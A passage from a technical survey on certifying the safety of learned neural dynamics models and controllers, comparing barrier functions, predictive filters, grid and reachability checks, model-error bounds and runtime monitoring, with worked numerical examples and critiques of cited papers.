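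| | Hamilton–Jacobi | Barrier function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | a value function on a grid of states | a function b and a proof that it is valid | a small terminal set |
| Online | evaluate the stored function | optimise one input under one condition | optimise a plan of T steps |
| Certified set | the largest, up to grid error | usually only part of it | all states with a backup plan |
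| Model error | worst-case disturbance in the computation | margin L_b w̄ | tightened constraints |

The choice of method often depends on the number of states. With 100 grid points per axis, a Hamilton–Jacobi computation stores 10⁸ values for four states and 10¹² for six, which is 4 terabytes at four bytes each. For a quadrotor with ten states, it is infeasible without approximation. A predictive filter scales far better, since a ten-step plan for ten states and three inputs has only 130 variables. But it has to solve an optimization problem at every step, and that problem is non-convex when the model is a neural network.

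The predictive filter's backup plan runs over many steps, so the tightening must cover the error that accumulates along the plan, a difficulty that invariance avoids. If the horizon is long, the filter needs a contraction tube or an equally effective method.

A barrier filter takes little computation online in any dimension, but it needs some allowed input to satisfy the robust inequality at every state in the set. At a state where no allowed input does, the filter has nothing to return. For a nonlinear plant, it is hard to find a suitable b and to prove that it is suitable. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that barrier conditions are generally sufficient but not necessary, so the plant may be safe even if the search for a barrier fails.

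A barrier proof can fail because trajectories may move briefly towards the edge of the safe set before turning back. Samari and colleagues describe *k-inductive* barriers, which allow the barrier value to worsen by a limited amount at individual steps as long as it is no worse after every k steps. With a learned model, this requires predicting k steps ahead, so the proof must again account for the k-step model error.

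### Checking the condition on a grid

A region contains infinitely many states, but a computer can check a barrier or Lyapunov condition at only finitely many of them. The usual way to extend these checks to the rest of the region is to use a Lipschitz constant. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* proves the standard result for a Lyapunov function V and a controller π.

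Let every state in the region lie within τ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes the input by at most L_π τ, where L_π is the controller's Lipschitz constant. State and input together change by at most (1 + L_π)τ in the sum-of-entries norm that the paper uses, so the plant's next state changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ and its value of V by L_V times that. The current value V(x) changes by at most L_V τ. The decrease in V can therefore differ from its value at the grid point by at most L_Δ τ, where

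L_Δ = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V

It is enough to check at each grid point that

V(g(x, π(x))) + L_V w̄ < V(x) − L_Δ τ

The term L_V w̄ covers the model error, as in the robust barrier condition. In the paper, this error bound varies with the state and comes from a Gaussian process, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

The paper's method uses this check to learn safely. It starts with a controller that is stable in a small region, takes measurements only inside the certified region, and enlarges that region as the model improves. On a simulated pendulum, it optimised a neural controller without letting the pendulum fall.

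The number of grid points needed depends on the margin by which the condition holds. Suppose L_Δ = 8 and the margin is 0.01 at every grid point, after subtracting the model error. Then τ can be at most 0.01/8 = 0.00125. In the maximum norm, each grid point covers an interval of length 0.0025 along each axis, so the range from −1 to 1 needs 800 points per axis.

| States | Grid points | Time at 10 million checks a second |
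|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640,000 | 0.06 seconds |
| 4 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 11 hours |
| 6 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 830 years |

If the constant 8 is for the sum-of-entries norm instead, the spacing must shrink by a further factor of n, which means 256 times as many points for four states.

These points take less effort than the samples that cover a plant's model error, because each one requires a calculation rather than an experiment. Samari and colleagues distinguish this indirect approach, which fits a model first, from a direct one that checks the condition on measured transitions. The direct approach has no w̄, but if it relies on a Lipschitz cover, it needs a measurement at every grid point, which would take 130 years for the four-state grid at 100 measurements a second.

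Model error and grid spacing both reduce the same margin. If a slightly worse model used up 0.008 of the 0.01, the grid would have to be five times finer, with 25 times as many points in two dimensions and 625 times as many in four. It can therefore be worth improving the model just to make the verification computationally feasible.

Checking V on a grid can't prove that it decreases all the way to the equilibrium. V can fall by at most its current value, which is close to zero near the equilibrium, but the required margin L_Δ τ stays the same. So the check always fails within a distance τ of the equilibrium, and usually somewhat further out. The designer has to treat that neighbourhood separately, for example with a linear model. This may not matter if the aim is only safety, because a barrier does not require the state to converge.

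### Making the constants smaller

The number of grid points grows as L_Δⁿ, so a smaller L_Δ greatly reduces the number needed. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, reduce this constant in two ways. They consider plants with random disturbances of known distribution and certify that, with probability at least ρ, a neural controller reaches a target without entering an unsafe region.

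The certificate is a non-negative function V that is at most 1 at every initial state, at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe region, and falls on average at each step until the plant reaches the target. Large values of V indicate danger, the opposite of the convention for b. Because V starts at or below 1 and does not rise on average before the plant reaches the target, it reaches 1/(1 − ρ) before then with probability at most 1 − ρ, which gives the guarantee.

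V must rise from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) between the initial and unsafe regions. If the regions are one unit apart and ρ is 0.999999, V's Lipschitz constant must be at least 999,999. Badings and colleagues instead train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so the lower limit on its Lipschitz constant falls to 13.8. The averaging condition becomes somewhat stricter for the logarithm, but they find that the smaller range matters more. In their example with ρ = 0.9999, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser along each axis, so a two-dimensional grid needs at least 3,600 times fewer points.

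The second improvement is a tighter bound for the networks themselves. The example in the paper has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with the weights

A₁ = [[4, −1], [−1, 1]], A₂ = [1, 2]

In the sum-of-entries norm, a matrix's stretching factor is its largest column sum of absolute values. The factors are 5 and 2, so the product bound is 10. This product uses a factor of 2 for the output's response to each hidden neuron, although the factor for the first neuron is only 1. Halving the first neuron's weight in the norm lowers the first matrix's factor to 4/2 + 1 = 3 and the bound to 3 × 2 = 6.

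ReLU allows a further reduction, because ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|. For the x part, we can multiply the matrices before taking the norm. The product A₂A₁ = [2, 1] has norm 2, so the bound becomes the average of 2 and 6, which is 4. No valid bound could be smaller, since the slope is 4 where only the first neuron is active.

Computing the weights takes one pass through the network and no optimisation, which suits a procedure that retrains the network many times. The verifier refines the grid only where the condition fails narrowly. If the function itself is wrong at a point, refinement cannot help, so the procedure adds the point to the training data. Badings and colleagues report certifying probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent. Training adjusts the controller along with the certificate, so the guarantee covers the final controller, not the initial one.

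### Linear bounds that follow the network

A Lipschitz constant allows a function to change at its maximum rate in any direction, even if the function clearly slopes one way. For x² on the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, the constant 2.2 and the value at the midpoint only place the function between 0.78 and 1.22. Two straight lines give a much tighter bound, since x² lies between 2x − 1 and 2x − 0.99, which are only 0.01 apart. For a ReLU network, the best possible lines coincide in any cell where no neuron switches on or off.

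In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) certify the safety of learned neural network models with Gaussian noise. They divide the safe set into cells and use a standard tool to find linear upper and lower bounds on the network in each cell. They then use optimisation to search for a degree-4 polynomial B. It must never be negative, must be at most η at the initial states and at least 1 in the unsafe region, and must rise by at most β per step on average. The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least 1 − (η + βN).

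The table gives some of the single-threaded results. In the last column, an additional controller acts on the model in the cells where β is too large.

| System | States | Hidden layers × neurons | Cells | Time for B | Safety probability | With extra controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 120 | 5 s | 0.995 | not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 6 min | 0.492 | 0.951 |
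| Cart with pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 3.7 h | 0.599 | 0.985 |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 6.7 h | 0.384 | 0.951 |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 2.9 h | 0 | 0.951 |
| Two-link arm | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 26 min | 0.088 | 0.951 |

A few thousand cells are few for four dimensions, compared with the hundreds of billions of points in the grid example. But without the extra controller, the guarantees are weak for everything except small pendulum networks. For the arm, 288 cells give fewer than three divisions per axis, so the linear bounds are probably very loose. Replacing the linear bounds with constant ones, which ignore the slope, lowered the probability for the smallest pendulum network from 0.995 to 0.468.

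The probabilities are also weaker than they look, because the published values of β fit the formula only for N = 1. For a pendulum network with two layers, the study gives a probability of 0.919 and a β of 0.079, but over ten steps the same B would guarantee only about 0.21. The extra controller lowers β to a millionth in all the cases above that needed it. A thousand further steps would then reduce the guaranteed probability by only 0.001, and the rest of the gap below 1 would come from the initial η.

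All these probabilities apply to the network with added Gaussian noise, not to the robot or pendulum it models. For them to apply to the plant as well, the averaging condition would have to hold for every next state within w̄ of the prediction.

### Propagating whole sets

Instead of searching for a barrier, one can compute the set of states that a system can reach. A method that encloses this set in a box at every step can lose accuracy quickly. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees. The true set keeps its size, but the enclosing box grows by a factor of up to √2 per step, or up to 32 over ten steps.

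Shen and Chou (2026) avoid much of this in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* by storing each set as a linear function of the initial uncertainty plus a small interval for everything nonlinear. The linear part tracks a rotation exactly. Their program, DiffReach, runs on a graphics processor and handles neural networks, differential equations and combinations of the two.

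For an untrained network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, it computed ten-step sets about 100 times as fast as CROWN, a leading method for bounding networks, and its sets were only slightly larger. For a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 states, it computed the sets for 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, these sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those estimated from 100,000 simulated samples. Samples can miss extreme cases and so underestimate the true width, which means the true average ratio is at most 1.37.

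The method works less well on some systems. For a planar arm with ten joints and 40 states, the computed set of tip positions was 0.84 wide along one axis, compared with 0.48 for the samples. Splitting the initial set into 512 parts reduced the width to 0.74 but increased the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. Over long horizons, the computed set can become infinitely large. This happened in 42 per cent of the runs in a test with a neural quadrotor controller, and splitting the initial set lowered the share to 24 per cent.

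Handling 72 dimensions is an advance over grids, but it is possible because the reachable sets prove less, covering only one starting region and a finite time. They prove permanent safety only if, after some number of steps, the reachable set fits back inside the starting region and no constraint was violated on the way. The same argument can then be repeated, provided that the controller depends only on the state.

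Shen and Chou also use the reachable sets in training, by penalising their size, and in planning. The training penalty made the sets much smaller with little loss of prediction accuracy. In planning, the constraint on the reachable set is a penalty in the cost function, so the planner can still choose a plan that violates it. A certificate therefore requires checking the chosen plan afterwards. As Shen and Chou acknowledge, the guarantees hold only for the learned model. Covering the plant as well would require enlarging the set by w̄ at every step.

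### Computing the invariant set itself

In *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) compute a safe set for a ReLU model without assuming a formula for the set's shape. They divide the permitted region into boxes and discard every box from which they cannot show that an allowed input leads back into the remaining set. Each removal may cause other boxes to fail this check, so they repeat it until a pass discards nothing, at which point the remaining set is invariant.

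In the example from the start of this section, suppose the actuator is weaker, with |u| ≤ 0.15, and the model error is still 0.05. From x = 1, even the strongest input may lead to 1.1, which is outside the limit |x| ≤ 1, so the states at the edge must be removed. With boxes 0.1 wide, successive passes cut the limit on |x| from 1 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the sixth pass changes nothing. Without boxes, the limit would approach 0.5 but never reach it. The procedure with boxes always ends, because there are finitely many boxes and each pass except the last removes at least one.

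Li and colleagues check each box by first bounding the network's output with intervals and then, where necessary, solving a mixed-integer linear program. Each program grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. The number of boxes still rises exponentially with the number of states. Forty divisions per axis give 1,600 boxes for two states and 2.56 million for four, and each box may need its own program, possibly in several passes. If the boxes are too coarse, the procedure may discard them all.

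If an MPC controller requires the predicted state to stay in the finished set, a valid plan exists at every later step, and no separate terminal set is needed. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated lane keeping and report computing times short enough for real-time use. Their guarantee is for the network model. For it to hold for the plant too, each box must lead back into the set with a margin of at least w̄, as in the example.

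### A filter that interpolates between safe actions

Lipschitz constants can also replace the online optimisation in a filter. Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, propose this for a flexible aircraft wing that has to withstand turbulence. During training, MPC determines which inputs are safe at each state, and a learning algorithm chooses among them. In flight, the filter interpolates between inputs certified at nearby training states.

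Suppose an input certified at a training state leaves the next state at least m away from the nearest constraint. If the plant applies the same input from a state at distance d from the training state, the next state differs by at most L_f d, so the input is still safe for one step as long as d ≤ m/L_f. With m = 0.1 and L_f = 2, the training states must again cover the state space, with every state at most 0.05 from one of them.

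As with the car near the wall, meeting the constraint at the next step is not enough, so the margin m must be measured from the edge of an invariant set. Delays make this harder. Kostelac and colleagues consider plants where an input mainly affects the state two steps later. The calculation then has to include the previous input, which has not yet had its main effect, and the error can grow over both steps.

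The claimed guarantee covers only states near the training distribution, and even there it depends on a Lipschitz constant that holds for the real wing. An estimate of that constant from sampled slopes can be too low, and a gust may carry the wing to a state far from the training data. In either case the filter could pass an unsafe input, so it also needs a test that detects when the state is too far from the data and a backup controller for when that happens.

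## Checking that the guarantee holds for the real system

Most of the proofs of contraction, stability and invariance described so far concern a learned model, and the plant may behave differently. This is the main objection to the system-theoretic approach. A stable model can fit every measurement of an unstable plant, so a proof about the model doesn't apply to the plant without a bound on the difference between them.

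### Why the model's stability still helps

The objection is correct that the contraction approach requires the bound w̄, but the Lipschitz approach requires it too and multiplies it by far more. At a contraction rate of ρ = 0.9, the tube never exceeds w̄/(1 − ρ) = 10w̄, while a Lipschitz constant of 1.2 without feedback gives an error bound of about 45,000w̄ after 50 steps.

A simple example shows what happens to the certificate when the model is seriously wrong. Suppose the model under feedback is x⁺ = 0.9x, the plant under the same feedback is x⁺ = (0.9 + ε)x, and the bounds hold for |x| ≤ 1. The largest model error in that region is w̄ = ε, so the tube around a plan that stays at the origin has radius 10ε. If ε = 0.05, the radius is 0.5 and the certificate is valid. If ε = 0.15, the plant is unstable and the radius is 1.5, so the tube extends outside the region where w̄ holds and the certificate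 fails. A correct w̄ therefore reveals the unstable plant, provided that someone checks that the tube stays inside the region.

The factor 1/(1 − ρ) is sensitive to errors in ρ when ρ is close to 1. If the designer uses 0.95 and the true rate is 0.98, the tube should be 50w̄ instead of 20w̄.

Sometimes the plant is known from physics to be stable. For example, two identical rooms that receive the same heating converge to the same temperature, because the warmer one loses heat faster. In such cases, the plant's contraction rate can replace the model's in the tube, and the error bound w̄ only has to hold at the predicted states. Years of operation under an existing controller can also be good evidence of stability, but only for the plant with that controller.

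### Imitating a stable controller

A network trained to imitate a trusted controller can fail to keep the loop stable. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can happen even when the plant is incrementally stable both on its own and under the original controller, which they call the expert.

The learner fits a controller to recorded runs of an expert, each H steps long. For the family of problems in the proof, a learner can reduce the imitation error on the expert's own trajectories to some ε, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. But for any algorithm that produces a smooth, deterministic controller, the family contains a plant and an expert for which the controller's cost in operation is at least a constant times 1.05^H ε, up to a cap that depends on the controller's smoothness. The factor 1.05^H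 is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof relies on pairs of plants and experts in which each expert stabilises its own plant but destabilises the other. For example, take the plants x⁺ = 0.5x + u and x⁺ = 0.5x − u, with the experts u = −x and u = x. Each expert turns its own plant into x⁺ = −0.5x, which is stable, and the other plant into x⁺ = 1.5x, which is unstable. If x is zero throughout the recorded runs, the learner cannot tell from the data which plant it has. In this example, the learner could avoid instability by applying no input. In the paper's construction, which starts from linear systems with two states, applying no input would imitate the expert badly, so the learner has to risk destabilising one of the plants.

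The result has several conditions:

- The learner does not know the plant's equations and cannot run further experiments or consult the expert.
- The learned controller is a smooth function of the current state. It may add random noise, but the noise cannot depend on the state.
- The expert's runs leave some directions of the state space almost unexplored. If the runs are spread widely enough, ordinary imitation works, even for a plant that is unstable without its controller.

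It is also a worst-case result, so it shows that such plants exist but not that they are common. If the plant is known, the learner can consider only controllers that stabilise it. In simulations of a difficult plant from the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors accumulated more slowly with diffusion policies, which draw inputs from a learned distribution. Applying several predicted inputs before measuring again helped further. However, applying no input at all gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned controller.

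If the learned loop is incrementally stable, its closed-loop cost is at most C/(1 − ρ) times the imitation error, where C is a constant. The stability proof must therefore cover the learned loop. The reactor certificate of Alsmeier and colleagues meets this requirement in principle, because its MPC design tolerates a bounded input error at every feasible state, not only at states on the expert's trajectories.

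### Bounding the model error without a cover

If a Lipschitz cover needs too many samples, w̄ has to come from another assumption. The main options are below.

| Method | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | a known bound on the norm of the unknown function | the norm bound or the kernel is a guess |
| Conformal prediction | calibration data drawn like the data in operation | a new controller visits different states |
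| Extreme value theory | independent samples and a bounded error | the samples miss a rare, large error |
| Ensemble | disagreement between networks reflects their error | the networks share a mistake |

**Gaussian processes.** For an unknown function h and noise-free data, a Gaussian process with prediction μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z) gives the bound

|h(z) − μ(z)| ≤ Bσ(z)

where B is an upper limit on the norm of h. The norm depends on the *kernel*, a function that sets how closely values at neighbouring points are related, and is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Measurement noise adds a further term, and the bound then holds only with a chosen probability.

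B cannot be determined from data. The smallest norm of any function that fits the data is only a lower bound, just as sampled slopes give only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant. The multiple of 3 that Dubied and colleagues assumed for their quadrotor plays the same role as B. The error bound also depends on the choice of kernel. With the common squared-exponential kernel and a single sample, σ at a distance of 0.1 from the sample is 0.10 for a length scale of 1 but 0.47 for a length scale of 0.2. Too long a length scale can therefore make the bound several times too small.

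Conformal prediction bounds the model's error without using a norm or slope. The engineer measures the error on held-out transitions, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and takes a high percentile as the bound. With 5,000 transitions and a target of 95 per cent, the bound is the 4,751st smallest error. If a new transition comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error is within the bound with at least 95 per cent probability.

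A one-step error bound that holds only with some probability is much weaker than one that always holds. If errors at successive steps were independent and each stayed within the bound with a probability of exactly 95 per cent, a run of 100 steps would have less than a 1 per cent chance of staying within the bound throughout. Using the largest error in each run as one data point makes the probability apply to the whole run, but each data point then requires a complete run.

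The controller can also break the assumption that the calibration data and the operating data come from the same distribution. Suppose the model error is 0.01 times a vehicle's speed, and the calibration data come from a cautious controller that never exceeds 10 metres per second. The bound is then at most 0.1. If a new controller drives at 20 metres per second, the model error is 0.2 at every step. Calibration data should therefore come from the final controller, and any later change to that controller requires new data.

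Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural certificate on recorded trajectories and bound the probability that it fails on a new one. The bound depends on how many of the recorded trajectories are needed to determine the certificate, and it scales better with the number of states than earlier bounds that grow exponentially. The guarantee assumes that the new initial state comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and it covers only a finite horizon.

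### Ensembles and what they leave out

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task. Where their outputs differ widely, the model is probably inaccurate. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, 2024) train five networks and use three times the standard deviation of their outputs as the error bound. A Hamilton–Jacobi computation then gives the safe set for any error within that bound.

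They tested it on a simulated pendulum that must stay within 0.6π radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the computed safe set lay entirely inside the true one, but a set based only on the networks' average prediction did not. A conformal bound with 5,000 calibration samples and 95 per cent coverage produced an empty safe set. That bound was the same at every state, so the regions with the largest errors determined its size everywhere. Dividing each error by the ensemble's standard deviation before sorting would give a conformal bound that varies with the state and could be less conservative.

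In a hardware test, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, carried a payload at constant speed inside a rectangle. The controller based on the ensemble bound kept the robot inside from two starting states, while the controller that ignored model error let it leave from two others nearby. This is encouraging, but four runs give little evidence about how often the bound fails.

The guarantee holds only if the real error is within the ensemble's bound at every state, and Wang and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty heuristic. Networks trained only on dry asphalt can make similar predictions for a wet road that are all wrong. If five networks predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, a bound of three standard deviations extends about 0.04 either side of the mean, so a true value of 1.10 is far outside it.

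Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use disagreement in a different way. Each network in their ensemble predicts both the next state and the variance of the plant's random noise. Their filter, UPSi, compares the noise variance with the variance between the networks' predictions and plans only where

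noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

averaged over the state's components, is above a threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the disagreement one of 0.01, the ratio is 0.9.

Inside this "certain set", the proof assumes that the model has negligible bias and does not underestimate the noise. It then builds an ellipsoidal tube from the noise and a bound on the linearisation error, and shows that the tube contains every state the plant can reach. The disagreement between the networks determines where the filter may plan but does not widen the tube. The disagreement test would therefore miss an error that all the networks share, and the tube would not account for it.

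For a cart that balances a pole, the tube contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories from one starting state. This simulation used a very accurate model and assumed known Lipschitz constants and a known noise limit. For the learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the tube, left out the feedback and applied the certainty test only to the planned states and inputs. They acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantee. The table compares this simplified version with XMPSC, an older filter that uses similar networks but has no certainty test. The ranges in the table are over eight repetitions.

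| | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Inputs that UPSi changed after training | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| UPSi's computing time per step | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi also violated fewer constraints than XMPSC during training, and the trained controllers performed about equally well. But UPSi is far too slow for a real drone, and the drone's tube used a noise limit that corresponds to only 40 per cent probability. The experiments support the certainty test as a practical safeguard more than they support the theorem.

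### A statistical guarantee tested on robots

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) combine an error bound estimated from samples with a contraction tube in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*. Their 2020 planner relied on sampled slopes of the model error, and noise can make those slopes arbitrarily steep.

The newer method uses a second network, w(x, u), instead of these slopes. The network is trained to predict the largest model error at each state and input. The method then uses extreme value theory to estimate φ, the largest amount by which the real error exceeds this prediction anywhere in the trusted domain. The resulting bound, w(x, u) + φ, varies with the state and includes the noise.

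The method also learns a contraction metric and plans only trajectories whose whole tube stays inside the trusted domain and clear of obstacles. It estimates five constants, each with 0.99 confidence, so the confidence in the complete guarantee is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The method assumes that the noise is bounded, the samples are independent and some feedback can make the plant's trajectories converge.

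The error bound grows with distance from the plan, and part of the contraction has to offset that growth. For the Jackal, a wheeled robot, the contraction rate was 0.328 per second. The constants imply an offset of 0.078, which leaves about 0.25, so the tube stays finite.

| System | Runs | Average tracking error | Same, for a planner without the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadrotor, 10 states | 100 | 0.021 | 5,470 |
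| CrazyFlie, a small real quadrotor | 60 | 0.066 | 0.198 |
| Jackal | 24 | 0.193 | 0.512 |

All runs of the full method stayed within their tubes. The CrazyFlie's flights under the simpler planner all ended early because the drone strayed too far from the plan, so 0.198 probably understates that planner's error. On the Jackal, 40 per cent of runs had collisions when planning used the learned model but ignored the tube when checking for obstacles. The method found no plans across a patch of rough ground, where its error bound was large. On all three systems the older Lipschitz estimate was infinite, so it could not certify any plan.

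This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, but there were few hardware runs. Even if the Jackal's 24 runs had been independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Knuth and colleagues took the CrazyFlie's samples from recorded flights and thinned them to make them approximately independent.

### Checking a finished certificate

A reviewer can check a certificate in the following order. The first three steps need no new experiments.

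1. **Find the region on which w̄ and ρ hold.** They must hold on a common region of states and inputs, and use the same distance. The Jackal's region includes forward speeds only from 0.3 to 1.2, so the guarantee does not cover bringing the robot to a stop.
2. **Check that the tube stays inside that region.** This includes the inputs after the feedback has corrected them.
3. **Look for constants estimated from the wrong side.** A bound is unsafe if w̄, ρ or a Lipschitz constant is too low. The smallest eigenvalue of a contraction metric is unsafe if it is too high, because it converts the metric's distance back into ordinary distance. An estimate from samples needs a justified margin in the right direction.
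4. **Run the final controller on the plant and compare held-out trajectories with the tube.** A trajectory that leaves the tube refutes the certificate, unless the measurement is wrong. If N independent runs all stay inside, the probability of leaving is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence.

For the last step, 3,000 runs without a failure would support a claim that the failure probability is at most one in a thousand per run. Supporting one in a billion would take three billion runs, so testing can't replace the proof at that level. The runs must also be new, because if the designer widens the tube after seeing a failure, the same runs no longer provide an independent test.

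### Monitoring during operation

The plant may change after certification, for example through wear or a new payload. A monitor can test the one-step bound during operation by comparing each measured state with the model's prediction from the previous measurement. If the measurements are exact, a difference above w̄ shows that the bound is false at that point. With measurement errors of up to v̄, the difference must exceed w̄ + (1 + L_g)v̄ to show this, because an error in the earlier measurement also affects the prediction.

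If a one-step error exceeds w̄, the guarantee no longer applies, although the plant may still be safe if the tube has room for the extra error. The monitor should also check whether the plant's state stays inside the tube. If the state leaves the tube even though every one-step error was within w̄, either the contraction rate is wrong or the controller differs from the one in the proof.

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) presents a way to monitor a neural controller together with its barrier function, without needing the plant's equations. The monitor reports a state if the state is unsafe, if its barrier value is negative, or if that value falls faster than the barrier condition allows. The last test estimates the rate of change from two successive measurements, so it cannot confirm a violation smaller than the estimation error.

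Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. Before any repair, the drone was in a safe state 93.99 per cent of the time, but the condition on the barrier's rate of change held only 45.38 per cent of the time. A failed barrier condition therefore doesn't reliably predict an imminent collision, though it does show that the barrier function doesn't prove the drone safe. Retraining the controller and barrier on the reported states raised the time in safe states to 99.13 per cent and the time the condition held to 90.66 per cent. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe raised the time in safe states to 96.61 per cent, so the barrier's earlier warnings were useful. But Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the repaired controller, and its barrier condition still fails about 9 per cent of the time.

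A monitor protects the plant only if a backup controller can still act in time, and the backup's guarantee must not depend on the bound that has just failed. For the car whose model was trained only on dry asphalt, the error on a wet road can't be detected until the car brakes hard. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the car is moving 0.3 metres per second faster than predicted, which a good sensor can detect. If the car first brakes 150 metres from the wall, the alarm comes too late, because stopping takes 200 metres. Braking fully for a moment further back would have revealed the error while the car could still stop.
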